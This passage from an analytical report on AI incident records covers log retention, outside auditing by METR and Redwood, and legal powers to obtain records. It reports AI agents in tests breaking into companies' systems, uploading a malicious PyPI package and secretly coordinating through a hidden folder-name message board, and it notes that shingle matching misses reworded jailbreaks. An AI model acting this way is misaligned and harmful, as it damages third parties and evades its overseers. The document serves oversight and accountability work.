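Anthropic keeps the classifier scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years, five years longer than the conversations themselves. A searcher could use old scores to see whether an account had repeatedly come close to a forbidden subject. But once the conversations are deleted, nobody can run a new classifier on them, so a searcher could not find behaviour that the old classifier did not measure.

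A written summary preserves more, but only what its writer thought important. Someone summarizing one of OpenAI's July runs might write that the agent had attempted a hacking task and failed, but would probably leave out the odd folder names that made up the message board.

For agents, keeping a table of actions, like the one for linking runs, may be better than keeping a summary, because a later search can still find outside connections and runs that shared a file. With such a table, reviewers in August could have seen that the January test had reached the public internet, but they might not have been able to tell a break-in from permitted use, because the table would not have included the model's instructions.

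Another option is to keep shingles, which are short overlapping sequences of words, usually stored as codes so that nobody can easily read them. Google's terms for its most capable cloud model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), mention anonymised shingles as part of its abuse monitoring. The standard way to compare two texts by their shingles is

similarity = shingles in both / shingles in either.

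A 20-word prompt contains 16 shingles of five words. If an attacker changes one word in the middle, five shingles change and 11 stay the same, so the similarity is 11/21, or about 0.52. Two unrelated prompts would score close to zero. Searching stored shingles could therefore find many of the near-copies used in best-of-N jailbreaking, or show whether anybody had already sent a newly discovered attack prompt. It would miss an attacker who reworded the whole request.

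#### Sealed storage

Sealed storage keeps the full records, but nobody opens them unless an investigation requires it. In principle, a later search can find everything it could find in an open archive, as long as the rules allow it. Rules that permit access only to flagged records would prevent the large scans that found Anthropic's incidents, since most of the transcripts in those scans had no flag. A workable rule might let an AI reviewer search the sealed archive for one described behaviour and show people only the matches.

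New systems from OpenAI and Anthropic give customers control over access to the records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the text on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under an encryption key that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's version lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

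This deals with most of the privacy and contract objections, and it should catch some attacks that single-request checks miss. But to search old traffic for a newly discovered kind of incident, a developer would need each customer to have kept the records, and The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers will store them under their own retention policies. A customer whose employee caused the incident may also not want to help. If the rolling window were 30 days, someone who spaced the four steps of the hospital attack six weeks apart would never have two of them in the window at once.

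#### Pausing deletion after an alert

A developer can also delete records on schedule but stop as soon as something suspicious happens, much as companies do under a legal hold. This saves only the records that still exist then, so it works best when alerts come early.

OpenAI's case shows how much it matters when a company pauses deletion. If OpenAI had kept training records for only 30 days and paused deletion at the alert of 27 June, it would have lost the records of the first arbitrary file, from April, and the agents' first note, from May. If it had paused deletion in late May, when an internal team saw the message board, it would still have had the record of the note but not of the file.

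Under a six-month limit, pausing deletion when Anthropic's review began on 23 July would have saved the January transcript only if the run had happened in the last nine days of January. The pause would also have had to cover all test transcripts, because the runs searched in July did not include the set that contained the incident. A wide pause is easy to reverse if the alert proves false, because the developer will only have kept some records a few weeks longer than planned.

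## Records held by private firms

Even when a company keeps all its records, it decides who else may read them. When Anthropic announced in July that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, nobody outside the company could count the runs or choose one to examine. Rep. Casar's office had to write to the company to ask what the runs covered.

### Levels of outside access

If a developer announces that it has searched 10 million test transcripts and found four break-ins, the kind of access it allows determines how much of that claim an outsider can check.

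| Access | What the outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Whether the account is consistent with itself and with what victims know | Everything about the transcripts |
| Selected transcripts | What the models did in the four break-ins | That there were only four |
| Queries run by company staff | Particular counts, such as how many runs contacted a public address | That staff searched every store and passed on the full result |
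| Direct search on the premises | How many incidents the company's search probably missed | That the company listed all its stores and deleted nothing |
| Legal power to demand records | Whether records the company did not volunteer contradict its account | That the records still exist |

Companies sometimes publish a transcript along with the summary. Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation of it. But readers can't tell from one transcript how many similar ones the company holds.

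An outsider who relies on company staff for transcripts can still make it harder for them to leave some out. The developer first numbers its transcripts in a list and publishes a hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if an entry were changed. The outsider then picks numbers at random, and the developer has to produce those transcripts. If it has lost or hidden 5 per cent of them, 59 picks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing transcripts. The test is nearly useless if the developer hides only four transcripts in 10 million, and it can't reveal a store of transcripts that was never listed.

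A legal power to demand records is not always better than a search that the company voluntarily allows on its premises. An authority that demands "all records of incidents" will receive only records of what the company has already recognised as an incident. To find other incidents, it would have to demand the unfiltered transcripts and have the staff and computing power to search them.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

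In one such arrangement, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026 to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, which made six days in all.

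OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The period excluded the training in May, when agents began leaving each other notes, and the days after 13 July, up to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

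The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests, contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR's list also included whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement did not cover these topics or OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

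The security alert of 27 June falls within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions did not include why staff let the run continue. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' conduct in great detail but say very little about the company's, although people at OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI assembled the datasets, and the investigators could request more data. For most of the message board's folder, they had to go through an OpenAI researcher. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI said it had encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and withdrawn it from its own researchers as well. The investigators could not run that model, so they could not re-run it from points in a transcript, the method that later changed Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents.

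The investigators had no power to demand a wider set of transcripts when their check showed how incomplete the first set was, but they could write in their report that records were missing. Each return visit followed a draft that raised questions or noted gaps.

An investigation on these terms depends on the company for its tools as well as its evidence. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave it free computing credits, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their rate limit on its model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, twelve readings of the whole set would take 13 hours at the original limit and 78 minutes at the final one, a large difference on a two-day visit. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis at first, and the company had to provide a version of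 the model without them.

#### What the investigators could publish

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

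According to a statement at the front of the public report, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators' choice of passages. Much of the dispute over such incidents is about what a model understood, which is harder to judge from a paraphrase than from the original words.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about the pressure they felt. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They write that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. There is no reason to doubt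 them, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that pressure.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four break-ins by its models, on broader terms.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days in three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
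| Records | Datasets for a period set by OpenAI | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees free to share confidential information |

The most important difference is that METR has a wider choice of transcripts, which lets it look for incidents that Anthropic has not reported. Anthropic had already found the January break-in while assembling these files. Anthropic must agree to any extension, but says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

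METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation by early November. On 5 November it published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions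 in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

This is close to a direct search, on the premises, of test and training records, but not of customers' conversations. METR could probably use it to look for another break-in during a security test, but could not use it to check a claim that no customer had received serious help with a weapon.

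Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Those on its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has also worked on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows. If it commissioned three and vetoed the critical one, readers would see two favourable reviews and might never learn of the third.

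#### Deep access and thin publication

METR's November work shows that a reviewer can see much more of a firm's records than the public can. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, including to data on training and on unreleased Anthropic models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

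The access still let METR disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The November redactions may be weak evidence of how Anthropic will apply its October terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that the research was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

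### Grounds for refusing access

The companies' most prominent concern has been trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to another. The worry is reasonable because transcripts can reveal which tasks a developer trains on and how its models reason, and a rival could copy both. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which McCandlish adds a safety argument for the November redactions. He thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and make the risks worse. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

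Several measures reduce the danger of leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps its embedded team's work from its other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. The companies and evaluators have also discussed banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once, and having company employees watch them at work. Having employees watch conflicts with METR's proposal, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that evaluators be able to interview staff in private. An employee may be less willing to describe an ignored warning with a colleague listening.

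Disputes over publication are harder, because the same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A neutral person with access to the unredacted text could settle them. For incidents, the overlap is probably small, since a report can state which model broke into whose system, and when, without revealing how the company trained the model. Trade secrets can justify redacting a report, but they are a poor reason to deny the logs to a reviewer bound by confidentiality.

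Users' privacy is a stronger ground for refusing access, because the people in the records never agreed to let an outsider read them. Removing names helps only partly, since someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable. A developer can start by opening its test and training records, where this objection is weakest. For customers' conversations, an outsider could write instructions for an AI reviewer that the company runs internally, and see only the counts and a few matches with personal details removed. In the New York Times case, a court went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

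Customer contracts may also restrict access to records. A hospital's supplier, for example, may have promised not to show the hospital's data to anyone, and breaking that promise could lead to a lawsuit and harm patients. New contracts can specify what kind of auditor may see records and under what conditions. For old contracts, the developer can ask the customer's permission, or leave out that customer's records and state how many it left out. Contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a legal demand may succeed where a voluntary request can't.

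A company can cite security as a reason to refuse outsiders access, because each new reader or copy gives thieves another way to reach the passwords in agent transcripts. Much of this danger disappears if the company has outsiders work on its own machines, stops them from taking copies away and logs what they open. METR also restricts its own staff's access to sensitive data and monitors its systems for attacks. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has judged the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II report would be better evidence, because the auditor tests whether the controls work over a period.

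A company's interests and the public's differ most over legal liability. The company's lawyers may fear that an evaluator's findings will become evidence in a lawsuit, and that showing the evaluator legal advice will end its privilege. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company can therefore withhold its lawyers' memo about a break-in and still show the transcript, which existed before any lawyer read it.

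The remaining concern is that companies fear being sued over incidents found in their records. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by limiting penalties for incidents that a company promptly reports, much as US aviation authorities do for pilots who report certain unintentional violations. This protection shouldn't limit compensation for victims. The risk of liability alone shouldn't justify refusing access, because the companies with the most to hide would then have the strongest grounds for refusing.

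### Why a company's own search cannot settle the question

A company that searches its own records and finds nothing more may be entirely honest. The argument that this can't settle the matter for anyone else has four premises:

1. A clean result depends on which records the company searched, how well its reviewers read them and how it classified what they found.
2. Outsiders can't check these choices from the published result.
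3. The company has an interest in a clean result.
4. When an interested party makes choices that nobody else can check, its conclusion can't settle a disputed question for other people.

Therefore a company's search of its own records can't settle whether further incidents occurred.

The argument applies when a company reports finding no incidents, and much less when it reports finding some. A company has little reason to invent a break-in, so Anthropic's report of four is good evidence that at least four happened, but weaker evidence that there were no others.

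Some arithmetic shows how much weaker. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that unreported incidents exist, and let *q* be the chance that the company would report nothing more if they did, because it either missed them or kept quiet. If a company with no further incidents always reports none, the chance that some exist despite a clean report is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent, a clean report lowers the chance only to 28 per cent. With the same *p*, the chance falls to 18 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, and to 4 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent. Outside access is useful because it can lower *q* by making mistakes and concealment harder.

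#### The companies' replies

Anthropic could fairly point out that it disclosed all four break-ins itself and withdrew its own favourable explanation of the first three. This is good evidence against deliberate concealment and weakens the premise about interest. It isn't evidence against honest mistakes, such as missing a set of transcripts in the July search, which even a company with no interest in the outcome could have done.

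A company can also reply that its own staff understand the records best, which is partly true. The outside investigators at OpenAI needed its researchers to explain how the datasets were made. But the investigators' doubts about those datasets led OpenAI to supply about 1,000 more transcripts. Outsiders are more likely than staff to question a choice that everyone inside the company takes for granted.

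A third reply, also correct, is that outside reviewers can't prove there were no incidents either. But they can publish their own estimate of what a search missed, so readers don't have to take the company's word for it. The conclusion should therefore be only that a company can't settle the question alone.

The number of records is part of the difficulty. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Six people reading transcripts full-time for a year, at 20 minutes each, would get through about 32,000, or one in 15,000 of those in Anthropic's large scan. They could cover far more with AI reviewers, so the tools and computing time they receive may matter more than another six people.

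#### Trusting the evaluator instead

Anthropic responds to demands for openness by saying that some safety information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators can then check the company's choices, but the public must trust the evaluators. Infobae reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal because so much of the evidence is redacted.

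In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to compare a company with. Other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it.

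Her argument is strongest for predictions about what future models might do. Whether a model broke into a company in January is a narrower question, and a trusted evaluator can answer much of it without publishing every transcript. But the evaluator also has interests, because the companies choose who reviews them and METR needs their cooperation. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that it accepts access and tokens from them. Evaluators would depend less on the companies if public money paid for their computing and the companies didn't choose them.

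### Powers to obtain records

Among public bodies, the European Commission has the most direct power over the companies' information. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act demands and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Providers that refuse or supply false or misleading information risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

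Stored logs appear to count as "additional information" if they are relevant to one of the provider's duties. For example, the Commission could ask for transcripts to judge whether a company had reported a serious incident or assessed a model's risks properly. It would have to explain why it needed them, so a demand for every transcript a company holds would be hard to justify. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so companies have a weaker case for refusing on those grounds.

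The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Because an evaluation only tests how the model behaves now, the Commission would still need an information request to get records of what the model did in the past.

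The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. As with the duty to report incidents, this probably makes the logs of OpenAI's unreleased research model harder to obtain than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A misconfigured test that reaches real companies might count as testing in real-world conditions, but the rule was written for planned trials, and no court has ruled on this.

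Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Auditors won't need to read any stored logs if they only have to confirm that a company has a written monitoring procedure. If they also have to confirm that the company followed it, they would need to read a sample of logs, including some that produced no flag, and check what happened to the flags. An audit that sampled only flagged records would have missed Anthropic's silent biological classifiers.

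The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026 can reach logs sooner, but only by agreement with the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. According to Reuters, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced the terms for METR. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI says that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

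At the end of September, the companies also signed the White House accord, which provides for outside reviews. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying them out. A company could satisfy it with an auditor who reads policies but no logs. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.
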